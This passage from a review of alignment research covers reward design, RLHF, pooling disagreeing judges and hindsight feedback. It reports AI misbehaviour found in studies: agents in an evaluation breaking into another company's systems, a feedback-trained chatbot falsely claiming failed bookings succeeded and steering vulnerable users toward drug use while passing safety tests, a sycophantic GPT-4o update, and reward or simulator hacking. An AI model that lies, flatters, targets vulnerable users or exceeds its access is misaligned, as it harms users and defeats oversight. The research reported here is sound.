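The growth rate measures how well the agents survive, which may differ from what people want. With the 80/20 split, a copy does what people reward only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if it always chooses the task. The split gives the fastest growth only because people reward the same choice in every copy at any one time. If each copy had its own user with independent wishes, always choosing the task would give the fastest growth.

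When people never reward the task action in a situation, the best share is zero, so the model covers strict rules as well as tradeoffs. Brennan and colleagues use the model to compare fixed weights with learning.

With fixed weights, the agent scores each action and is more likely to choose the one with the higher score. If the task has any positive weight, raising its value eventually makes the agent choose it almost every time, even where people never reward it. The robot's condition D > p − 2 describes the same problem. Giving the task zero weight prevents this, but the agent then neglects the task where people do want it done.

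A learning agent keeps a separate count, for each kind of situation, of how often people have rewarded each action, and chooses actions in proportion to those counts. With enough experience it matches what people reward, however valuable the task is. But it keeps learning, so later training can undo this. Suppose it starts with a count of 1 for each action, and people then always reward the action that follows the norm. If developers later move it to a test environment that rewards only finishing the task, it can unlearn the norm.

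| | After 98 rewards for conduct | After 998 rewards for conduct |
|---|---|---|
| How often it breaks the rule at first | 1% | 0.1% |
| Task-only rewards until it breaks the rule 10% of the time | 10 | 110 |
| Task-only rewards until it breaks the rule half the time | 98 | 998 |

Reversing the effect of ten times as much experience with people takes about ten times as much task-only training. But the agent starts breaking the rule long before it comes to prefer the task. If it remembered only its last 50 rewards, 25 task-only rewards would be enough to make it break the rule half the time, however long it had spent with people.

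Brennan and colleagues relate this to an incident in the summer of 2026. During an evaluation at OpenAI, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents working on cybersecurity tasks took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had one measure of success, and for 30–40% of the targets they couldn't achieve it in the intended way. They were in much the same position as the robot whose detour misses the deadline. Brennan and colleagues say the incident doesn't establish how the agents came to behave this way.

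A prohibition protects a rule from later training. In the counting example, it is like starting the agent with a count of a million for conduct, so that a few hundred task-only rewards make almost no difference. This makes sense when a single breach could end the deployment. But it also prevents experience from correcting the rule. If people want the forbidden action in 2% of generations, perhaps because the parcel is urgent, a population that never takes it lasts 50 generations on average before dying out. Whether to use a prohibition therefore depends on how bad one breach would be and how sure the designer is of the rule.

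In small neural networks, both the training target and the memory of past experience affected what the networks learned, which fits the theory. Brennan and colleagues do not claim that large language models work the same way. They also point out that an agent learns whatever its surroundings reward. If the recipient rates every delivery and the worker in the corridor rates none, the robot will learn that people never mind a blocked corridor.

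### Acting under moral uncertainty

A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an early example, "Cake or Death", by Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016). An agent doesn't know whether it ought to bake a cake for three people or kill them. Baking earns 1 point if baking is right, and killing earns 3 if killing is right. The agent can also ask a companion which is right before it acts.

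Asking first is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 points on average if the two views are equally likely, asking carries no penalty, and the wrong act earns nothing. Abel and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent finds the sensible policy. But killing at once is worth 1.5 points and baking at once only 0.5, so without the companion the agent would kill three people, because the view that favors killing assigns a larger reward, even though it is no more likely to be true.

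Knoks and Slavkovik object that the policy with the highest expected reward is not the same thing as the morally right policy. The agent asks first because asking has the highest expected reward, and any resemblance to moral behaviour is incidental. If the companion answers "death", the agent kills, which is the right thing to do according to the example's own reward function. Uncertainty about the moral reward therefore doesn't protect anyone if one of the candidate theories is bad.

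The usual formula for such decisions weights each theory's score for an action by the designer's confidence in the theory, or by the share of people who hold it:

expected score of action a = sum over theories t of c(t)·t(a)

In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) argue that the weights c(t) should also depend on the situation. Their example is a small firefighting robot in a hospital under military blockade. One room contains insulin that could save many lives if the blockade continues, and another contains an unconscious patient. The robot can save only one room. It has little time to predict how long the blockade will last, so its utilitarian score for the insulin is unreliable.

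Suppose 60% of people favour utilitarianism and 40% favour a rule to help anyone in immediate danger. For the left-hand room only, Szabo and Modgil reduce the utilitarian weight to 0.2 and raise the rule's weight to 0.8.

| | Insulin (left) | Patient (right) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian score | 1 | 0 |
| Rule-based score | 0 | 3 |
| Expected score, original weights | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Expected score, adjusted weights | 0.2 | 1.2 |

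The robot saves the patient either way. In this example, the adjustment matters less than capping the rule's score at 3 and the utilitarian score at 1.

Adjusting the weights separately for each action can also make the robot reject an option that scores highest under every theory. In another of their examples, the left-hand room scores 1 and the right-hand room 0 under one theory, and they score 4 and 3 under a second, so the left scores higher under both. But with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for the left, and 0.13 and 0.87 for the right, the left totals 2.2 and the right 2.61. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen with a broad class of such methods. They defend it as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses in the combined data.

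That defence is hard to accept for these numbers. If the second theory's scores for the rooms were 1 and 0 instead of 4 and 3, its preference and margin would be the same, but the left would now score 1 and the right 0. The robot's choice of whom to save would then depend on where somebody happened to put the zero on one theory's scale. If the weights were the same for every action, moving the zero would not affect the choice, though someone would still have to decide how many points of one theory equal a point of another.

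## Human judgement as the source of reward

Most of the methods so far need a designer to write down what matters. The alternative is to show people examples of an agent's behaviour, ask which they prefer, and train a program to predict their answers. This program, called a reward model, then supplies the agent's reward. Companies use this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train chatbots. It suits tasks where people can recognise a good result more easily than define one.

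A judge usually sees two examples, A and B, and picks the better one. The designer assumes that the choice depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The Bradley–Terry model predicts how often a judge will choose option A over option B from the difference between their rewards. If the rewards are equal, the judge picks A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the judge picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model, which assigns the rewards, until the predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The agent then learns to score highly on the reward model, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

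The formula assumes that all judges share one scale and that inconsistent choices are random noise. But judges also differ systematically. The person waiting for the parcel and the worker in the corridor want different things from the robot. Someone watching a video of the doorway may not know the worker exists. Even two people who see everything may disagree about how much saving two steps is worth. Such feedback is value-laden because it reflects the judge's own values as well as the robot's performance.

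### Pooling judges who disagree

Suppose people compare the robot's direct route with the detour. Some see only the delivery, so they value the direct route at 6 and the detour at 4. Others also count the worker's loss, which lowers their value for the direct route to 0 and leaves the detour at 4.

| Judges | Direct route | Detour | How often they prefer the direct route |
|---|---|---|---|
| See only the delivery | 6 | 4 | 88% |
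| Also count the worker's loss | 0 | 4 | 2% |
| Half of each | – | – | 45% |

To match a rate of 45%, the reward model must score the detour just 0.2 points above the direct route. Judges who see only the delivery put the direct route 2 points ahead, and those who count the worker put it 4 points behind, so neither group thinks the routes are that close. Averaging their valuations would put the detour ahead by 1 point.

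The learned gap is smaller because a strong preference and a mild one both count as a single choice. If the worker's loss from the blocked corridor were 60 instead of 6, the pooled rate would fall only from 45% to 44%. The mix of judges matters much more. If 60% of the judges saw only the delivery, the reward model would score the direct route higher, even though the detour would still have the higher average valuation.

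*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved that when judges differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't capture, Bradley–Terry training ranks the options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats the others. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), ranking by Borda count favours options that many people find acceptable over options with deep support.

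For example, suppose the robot can also wait until the corridor is clear. Of the judges, 60% rank the direct route first, waiting second and the detour last, while 40% rank waiting first, the detour second and the direct route last. The direct route beats each alternative 60% of the time. Waiting beats the direct route 40% of the time and the detour every time, for an average of 70%, so it gets the highest reward. Most judges prefer the direct route to waiting, though waiting may be a sensible compromise. If the designer had left the detour out of the comparisons, the direct route would have got the highest reward.

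Disagreement may be even harder to see in real reward models than in the formula. Designers often take a majority vote before training, which would discard the labels of a 45% minority. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that even when reward models were trained on every annotator's labels, the difference in reward was about as large for pairs annotators disagreed on as for pairs they agreed on.

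### Keeping the disagreement visible

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that annotators may disagree because more than one answer is valid. One study it cites, PRISM, covered 1,500 people from 75 countries and found that preferences about chatbots were subjective and depended on context.

A designer can preserve some of this by learning a range of scores for each option. In the robot example, the direct route's advantage over the detour is +2 for half the judges and −4 for the rest. The average is −1, and a designer could see from the standard deviation of 3 that people disagree.

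Comparisons alone may not reveal that spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.1 with a spread of 1 predicts the same choices as a gap of 1 with a spread of 10. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) adds coarse labels for the quality of each answer to help determine the scale.

Knowing who made each choice also helps, because a pooled rate of 45% could come from two opposed groups or from judges who all find the routes about equally good. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) discusses conditions under which the best single policy maximises average reward across different types of user. Finding that policy may require knowing each judge's type, which is often not recorded.

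If the designer can tell the groups of judges apart, they can train a reward model for each group, but they still have to combine the models' valuations. Suppose nine judges consider only the delivery for every one who also considers the worker. The average valuation is then 5.4 for the direct route and 4 for the detour, so the robot takes the direct route and blocks the corridor. If the designer instead uses the lowest group valuation for each route, the direct route scores 0 and the detour 4, so the robot takes the detour. This protects the minority but lets a small group overrule everyone else.

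Chatbots have more options than robots. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes three kinds of pluralism. Under Overton pluralism, a model presents the range of reasonable views. Under steerable pluralism, it adopts a requested view, and under distributional pluralism, its answers match the proportions in a population. The robot can't take both routes on one trip. It could take each route in proportion to the votes, but it would then block the corridor on 45% of trips, which might satisfy nobody.

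The survey adds that designers should state whose judgements they are using, such as those of a country or a subgroup. An earlier method simulated different communities with separate language models. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this method assumes each model represents its community well, which is hard to test. The paper uses data on people's actual values instead.

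A chatbot can cover every reasonable view across all its users and still tell each user only what that person already believes. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes this objection to measuring pluralism over a whole set of answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews a study of 11 models. In 48% of cases, the models sided with whichever party to a moral conflict the user was. If the recipient and the worker each asked about the blocked corridor, such a model might tell each of them that they were right.

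### How ratings can teach flattery

Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on human preferences makes it worse. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β·r), where r is the answer's reward and β is how strongly training favours high-reward answers, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

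Suppose a model endorses a user's mistake 20% of the time, and every endorsement scores 1 point more than every correction. After training, it endorses the mistake 40% of the time with β = 1 and 83% with β = 3. If it never endorsed the mistake before, this kind of training would not make it start.

Judges can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing such a reward gap. If endorsements win 60% of comparisons against nine in every ten corrections, but only 1% against the remaining one, they win 54% overall. Corrections still earn slightly more reward on average, because that one wins so decisively.

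Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour answers that endorse a user's mistaken belief over answers that correct it. For each question containing such a belief, they generated 64 answers of each kind and scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers had a higher average score on about 30–40% of questions. When the researchers repeatedly sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement with the mistake rose on those questions and fell on the rest. Training on preferences can therefore make a model more flattering on some questions and more honest on others.

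Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a user who is wrong. The penalty is just large enough to stop agreement from rising, which would be 1 point in the example above. They proved that this changes the trained model as little as possible, but did not test it. The method also needs a program that detects agreement reliably, and a model could learn to exploit that program's errors.

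They conjecture that flattery will be worse when the person who asked a question also rates the answer, because that person is more likely to share the mistake. Thumbs-up buttons in a chatbot collect this kind of rating. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company added these ratings to the reward for an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The update, which finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

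OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal that was keeping sycophancy in check. It didn't isolate how much the thumbs-up ratings contributed. Before the launch, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but its scores were good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. The user trials relied partly on the same ratings, so they were poorly suited to finding a fault that the ratings encouraged. OpenAI's launch checks had included no test for sycophancy, and the company said it would add one. It had also promised, in an earlier statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

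Human ratings are not the only source of flattery, and may not be the main one. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had published a version from each stage of training. The table shows how often each version agreed with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral.

| Model | After learning from general text | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
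|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

Across this and two other tests, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late increase, for OLMo 3, came from a further round of reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify.

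These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' explanation. In all three models' preference data, the answers that judges chose were more sycophantic on average than those they rejected, by a measure based on the model's internal activity. But if the reward favours agreement on only some questions, sycophancy can rise or fall overall. The models were also small, and other language models that had already gone through preference training had written many of their example answers. Yang and colleagues therefore could not rule out that some of the flattery came indirectly from human ratings.

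### Finding the users who are easiest to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the tool, and they gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of travelling.

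In another task, users discussed their problems as they might with a therapist. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use, and others for good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage the harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. If it had encouraged everybody, it would have lost the good ratings of the other 98%, so it earned the most reward by telling the two kinds of user apart.

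This makes the harm hard to find with ordinary tests. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues added safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. In the therapy task, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, though it improved the test scores. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations from training. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot steered more users away from booking instead.

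The users were simulated, so the study can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour, but it suggests that a small number could be enough. Williams and colleagues expect paid annotators to be harder to target, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will judge its answer.

### Changing what the judges want

An agent can also raise its ratings by changing the people who give them. Suppose the worker rates each of the first ten blockages as a loss of 6, then stops expecting a clear corridor and rates each later one as a loss of 1. If the robot always takes the direct route, it earns 0 on each of the first ten trips and 5 on each trip after that. The detour earns 4 every time. The direct route therefore earns a higher total for a robot that plans more than 50 trips ahead, although the worker still waits just as long at each blockage.

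In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write the reward as R_θ(s, a, s′), where θ stands for the person's present preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change θ as well as the state of the world. In their main example, an app can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates each later one at +100. An app that maximises the sum of his ratings will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

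Having the agent plan less far ahead would protect Bob, but it doesn't always help. A short-sighted app has more incentive to use clickbait, because it counts the immediate click but not the later loss of the user's trust. Carroll and colleagues therefore compared eight ways to decide which version of a person an agent should satisfy.

| Whose judgement counts | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The agent gains by making people easier to please |
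| The person at the end | The agent can ignore what they wanted before |
| The person at the start | They may be unable to change their mind |
| The person as they would have become without the agent | The agent can't help them develop further |
| The person at each moment, if the agent leaves their development unchanged | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person at the next step only | The agent uses clickbait and can't plan |
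| One version that the designer considers correct | The designer has to make a moral choice |
| Every version they could become, each of whom must prefer the agent's behaviour to inaction | The agent may be able to do nothing |

The last option permits only influence that every version of the person would endorse. In Bob's case, the sceptic and the believer disagree, so the app must do nothing. A good teacher might fail the same test if the version of the student who stayed ignorant would not have wanted the lessons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight options either encourages unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

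### Approval from faces and voices

A robot can also take its reward from how people react, so that nobody has to stop and rate it. Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, combined programs that recognise emotions in faces and voices:

r = k_face·(w_face · x_face) + k_voice·(w_voice · x_voice)

Each x lists how strongly the programs detect emotions such as happiness and anger. Each w gives those emotions positive or negative weights, and each k sets how much the face or the voice counts. The face program identified the right emotion 69% of the time on new people, but the voice programs were right only about a third of the time.

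Kingsford tested the reward on 437 ten-second video clips that people had labelled by how desirable it would be for a robot to cause such a scene. The reward's correlation with the labels was 0.49, so it accounted for about a quarter of their variation. It often mistook excitement for fear or anger. COVID restrictions prevented Kingsford from testing it with a robot.

Even with perfect emotion recognition, people's expressions would still be hard to interpret. The worker may smile out of politeness while stepping aside. A robot rewarded for smiles might also earn more by telling jokes than by keeping the corridor clear. Akalin and Loutfi note that social signals may also change too slowly to show which action caused them.

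### Keeping a lesson when the teacher leaves

If an agent keeps learning after its human judges leave, it can lose what they taught it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) demonstrated this in *Value Internalization*, using a grid of 25 squares. A simulated caregiver gave an agent 0.4 points for reaching a green square, and each move forward lost it 0.045 points. The agent learned to reach the square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, so moving forward only lost the agent points, and it soon stopped reaching the square.

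Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then gave the agent an internal social reward model, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards while the caregiver was present. The agent's total reward at each step was

R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

where R_e comes from the environment, R_s from the caregiver and R_i from the internal model. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. With this addition, the agent kept reaching the square as reliably as one whose caregiver had stayed.

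The internal model also helped the agent learn new tasks. After training with one obstacle, the agent practised alone with five and did nearly as well as an agent with a caregiver. An agent that stopped learning when the caregiver left did worse. In another test, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a second agent reached its goal, which required moving a boulder out of the way. The first agent kept helping after the caregiver left.

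These results depend on how well the internal model has learned. When Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it on a twelfth of the data, the agent earned more and more internal reward by moving in loops but reached the green square less often. The timing of praise also matters. If a caregiver had praised the agent for moving the boulder, as a human teacher might, it could have learned to value moving boulders whether or not that helped anyone.

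### The specification trap

The internal model also preserves the caregiver's values as they were when the caregiver left. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that any fixed target of this sort, including a reward model or a written set of principles, is insufficient for capable and autonomous systems. The argument has three premises:

- **Facts don't settle values.** A record of what people chose doesn't establish what they ought to choose. The philosopher David Hume made the general point in the eighteenth century.
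- **Values conflict without a common scale.** Following Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri holds that no correct set of weights exists for values such as liberty and equality.
- **AI changes what the concepts mean.** Suppose a designer trains an assistant to ask for consent, and users come to agree to everything because the assistant has won their trust. It still obtains consent in the original sense, but this no longer protects their autonomy.

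Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine one another. Collecting more choices doesn't help if they reflect values that can't be reconciled. Keeping several objectives separate doesn't help if their meanings change. Regular retraining only replaces one fixed target with another. Spizzirri wants an "open" system that uses contact with people to continually revise both its values and the concepts it uses to understand them.

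The premise about change is the most convincing reason to distrust a fixed target. For example, the penalty for blocking the corridor became useless once the worker started using the stairs. The other two premises also apply to open systems. Spizzirri accepts that nothing closes the gap between facts and values, and that an open system must still choose between conflicting values whenever it acts. These two premises are reasons to doubt that any reward is uniquely correct, but they don't show that a changing reward would be better.

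An open system also needs some rule for revising its values. If that rule is fixed, the designer has specified a procedure in place of a list of values. Spizzirri rejects a similar proposal from philosophers who think people construct moral truths by reasoning, arguing that someone would have to specify the right way to reason. The same objection seems to apply to open systems. Spizzirri acknowledges that the arrangements for monitoring an open system might themselves become fixed, but leaves this related difficulty unresolved.

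The evidence so far doesn't settle whether fixed targets make agents behave badly. Spizzirri cites a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues in which models behaved worse as agents with tools than ordinary tests had predicted. A fixed target could cause this, but so could a badly chosen reward or too narrow a range of training tasks. Lynch and colleagues didn't compare a fixed system with an open one, and Spizzirri leaves such experiments to later papers.

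Openness can also make things worse. In the example of the worker who gets used to blocked corridors, a reward that followed the worker's current ratings would reward the robot for wearing the worker down, whereas a reward fixed on the first day would keep the robot on the detour. Spizzirri accepts that people could manipulate an open system or its values could drift, but expects these problems to be easier to observe and correct. Carroll and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, because an agent that has changed its judges may receive excellent ratings from them.

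Spizzirri accepts that a fixed reward is often adequate for a tool that has a limited task and people monitoring it. A delivery robot on one floor probably qualifies, provided that someone occasionally checks whether people have started taking the stairs to avoid it.

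## Rewarding advice and conversation by later effects

A user who rates a chatbot's advice at the end of a conversation usually hasn't acted on it yet, so the rating is partly a forecast of how things will turn out. That forecast can be wrong even if the user's values never change. The chatbot has just supplied much of the information behind it, so it can earn a better rating by giving better advice or by making the user too optimistic.

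Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 20% chance that the one on sale has it. A suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. If the chatbot gives the true odds, buying is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the customer buys nothing and gets 0. If the chatbot exaggerates and the customer becomes 90% sure, buying seems to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The customer buys the television and gives a high rating, but the purchase is still worth −0.6 on average.

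Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish these two figures. The foresight value is the average utility under the user's own beliefs after the conversation. The hindsight value is the average under a world model, which is a program that predicts what will happen:

foresight value = sum over s of b(s)·U(s)

hindsight value = sum over s of P(s)·U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as the television having 8K. b(s) is the probability the user assigns to s, and P(s) is its probability under the world model. U(s) is the average utility the user would get from that point on, with later rewards discounted. The chatbot's words can affect U(s) in both formulas because they influence what the user does. They also change b(s), but they should not change P(s).

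| | Honest advice | Exaggerated advice |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight value | 0 | 0.8 |
| Hindsight value | 0 | −0.6 |

Training on foresight favours exaggeration, while training on hindsight favours honesty.

### Rating the result

Liang and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), changes what the judge knows when giving feedback:

1. The user talks to the chatbot and makes a decision.
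2. The world model simulates what follows.
3. The judge sees the conversation and the simulated result, and then gives feedback.
4. The chatbot trains on that feedback in the usual way.

Simulating the result produces training data without anyone having to live with bad advice. The judge learns either only some of what followed, such as whether the television the customer bought has 8K resolution (partial hindsight), or the full information (oracle hindsight).

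Liang and colleagues tested the method in an online shop, in restaurant recommendations and in advice about online courses. In each setting, the user could choose one of three options or none. Every option had a price and eight features, some of them unspecified. The chatbot could see all the details, but the user had to ask about the features and sometimes the prices. The chatbots were the open language models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the user, the judge and the world model. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and generated 1,200 separate test examples.

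True utility was 0 if the user chose nothing, −1 if the chosen option lacked a required feature, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price the user paid. If a user pays 400 for a suitable item when the cheapest suitable one costs 300, true utility is 300/400 = 0.75.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shop. Ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Training | User's rating | True utility |
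|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

With immediate feedback, at least 71% of the simulated customers must have bought something unsuitable, since no other result scores below 0. Yet the customers were almost perfectly satisfied when they gave their ratings. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback also raised satisfaction but lowered true utility, while hindsight raised true utility.

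Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios, with half using each version of Llama-3-8B. Participants could ask about a required feature or the price, and received answers the model had generated beforehand. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

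| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only the immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. The study is good evidence that people change their ratings when they discover advice was false. It is weaker evidence about long-term satisfaction, because the purchases were imaginary and the session took about five minutes.

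Training in the shop also affected performance on some other tasks. On a set of tests for false statements, Llama-3-8B averaged 44% accuracy before training, 43% after training with immediate feedback and 50% after hindsight training. A measure of sycophancy changed much less.

### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the world model don't give the chatbot a reason to distort anything, because the model's predictions don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user. In the television example, suppose the world model puts the chance of 8K at 30% instead of 20%. The purchase then appears to be worth −0.4, and honest advice still scores higher.

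But if the world model's estimate of that chance is 60%, the purchase looks worth 0.2, and training rewards the chatbot for talking the customer into it, although the true value is still −0.6. The chatbot didn't create the error and can't make it larger, but over thousands of training conversations it could learn to push whichever products the world model overrates. Keeping the world model separate protects against one way of gaming the reward, but the simulated result is still a proxy for the real one.

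Liang and colleagues also proved that hindsight feedback approaches an ideal judge's feedback as the judge sees further ahead. If the judge sees N steps, the error in comparing two policies is at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is about 1.1 points after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. It covers only what happens after the judge stops looking, not mistakes in the simulation up to that point.

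The separation can also fail if the world model is a language model that reads the conversation, because it may treat the chatbot's claims as true, just as the customer did. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt. However, the judge still reads the conversation and may reward flattery as well as the result.

Sometimes the simulation is accurate but leaves out what matters. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the customer couldn't see the prices. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight claimed that only the $950 model had adjustable racks, and the customer bought it. The true utility was 770/950 ≈ 0.81. With partial hindsight, the judge would see only that the racks were adjustable and would have no reason to object.

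Measuring regret could catch this. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) defines regret as what a user loses when the chosen option turns out worse than one they passed over. The customer's regret would be $180. To calculate it, the judge needs to know about the options the customer didn't choose, and real customers often never learn about them.

### When the simulated user is wrong

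The chatbot can also exploit the program that simulates the user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports a case of "user-simulator hacking". When an agent trained with a simulated user whose replies varied little, its training reward stayed high while its real competence fell. Training with a more varied simulated user avoided the problem.

Simulated users are also easier to please than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and were less likely to push back when the agent made a mistake. They also gave higher ratings. The overall scores from GPT-5.1, one of the simulated users, were too high by an average of 18% of the rating scale.

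These differences affect what an assistant learns. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare the results. When the simulated user was a language model merely instructed to play one, people preferred the trained assistant to the original 51% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. With a simulated user trained on real people's messages, the figure was 58%. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a similar advantage for a simulator trained on human conversations, although the nine users in its final tests were also simulated.

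Liang and colleagues checked their simulated user against people. In ten scenarios with 30 participants each, it preferred the same chatbot as the majority every time, and its purchasing decisions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small sample, though. A simulated user that agreed with the majority only 75% of the time would still match the majority in all ten about once in 18 attempts. The decisions were also simpler than, say, whether to leave a job.

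Even a perfect simulation leaves out the views of people who aren't asked to rate the advice. Suppose a chatbot advises people in the delivery robot's building on which route to request for their parcels. A recipient who cares only about the delivery would still prefer the direct route after learning the full results, so the chatbot would learn to recommend it even though it leaves the worker worse off. To account for the worker's loss, the designer would have to simulate the worker too and decide how much the worker's rating should count.

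### Dividing the credit for a conversation

A judgement on a whole conversation doesn't show which remarks led to the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. It is especially hard in conversation, where a friendly remark may not affect the result until ten turns later.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, address it in Sotopia, a simulated world in which two agents talk and each has a private goal. In one scene, an agent called Naomi tries to persuade a friend to share the only blanket on a cold camping night. After the conversation, GPT-4o scores how well Naomi achieved her goal, from 0 to 10. It then reads the whole conversation again and gives each of Naomi's remarks a weight A between 0 and 1 for its contribution. The reward for a remark is

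r = G·A

where G is the score for the conversation. If G is 9, remarks with weights of 1, ⅓ and 0 earn 9, 3 and 0. The rewards don't have to add up to 9, because several remarks may each have been important.

Yu and colleagues repeat this for two other dimensions, whether the conversation helped the relationship and whether the agent learned anything useful. They rescale each score to between 0 and 1 and average the three. A remark that scores 0.3 for the goal, 0.9 for the relationship and 0.6 for knowledge gets 0.6.

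GPT-4o assigns these labels using the whole conversation, but an agent in training needs a reward as soon as it speaks. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict the labels from the conversation so far. The agent's reward is again a forecast, but this one is learned from completed conversations.

They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 14 difficult scenarios. For the results in the table, its partner was a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's conversations.

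| Training | Goal score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.76 |
| Same reward for every remark | 5.61 |
| All the reward for one key remark | 6.64 |
| Weights that add up to the total | 6.74 |
| Independent weights | 7.21 |
| Independent weights, three dimensions | 7.81 |

The final agent scored much higher when GPT-4o had the whole conversation while labelling each remark (7.81) than when GPT-4o had only the conversation up to that point (6.69, slightly worse than imitation). In a separate test with GPT-4o as the partner, the trained agent scored 7.17, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o in the same role.

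The scores GPT-4o gave rose by 0.60 when Yu and colleagues added the relationship and knowledge dimensions, but the scores people gave rose only from 5.80 to 5.89. With just 28 conversations per method, the human difference could easily be chance. Yu and colleagues argue that the agent wasn't hacking its reward, because its scores also improved with five different partners and five different judges. But all of those were language models, which may share biases that people don't have, perhaps toward longer remarks. The trained agent's remarks averaged 77 words, about twice as long as the imitation model's.

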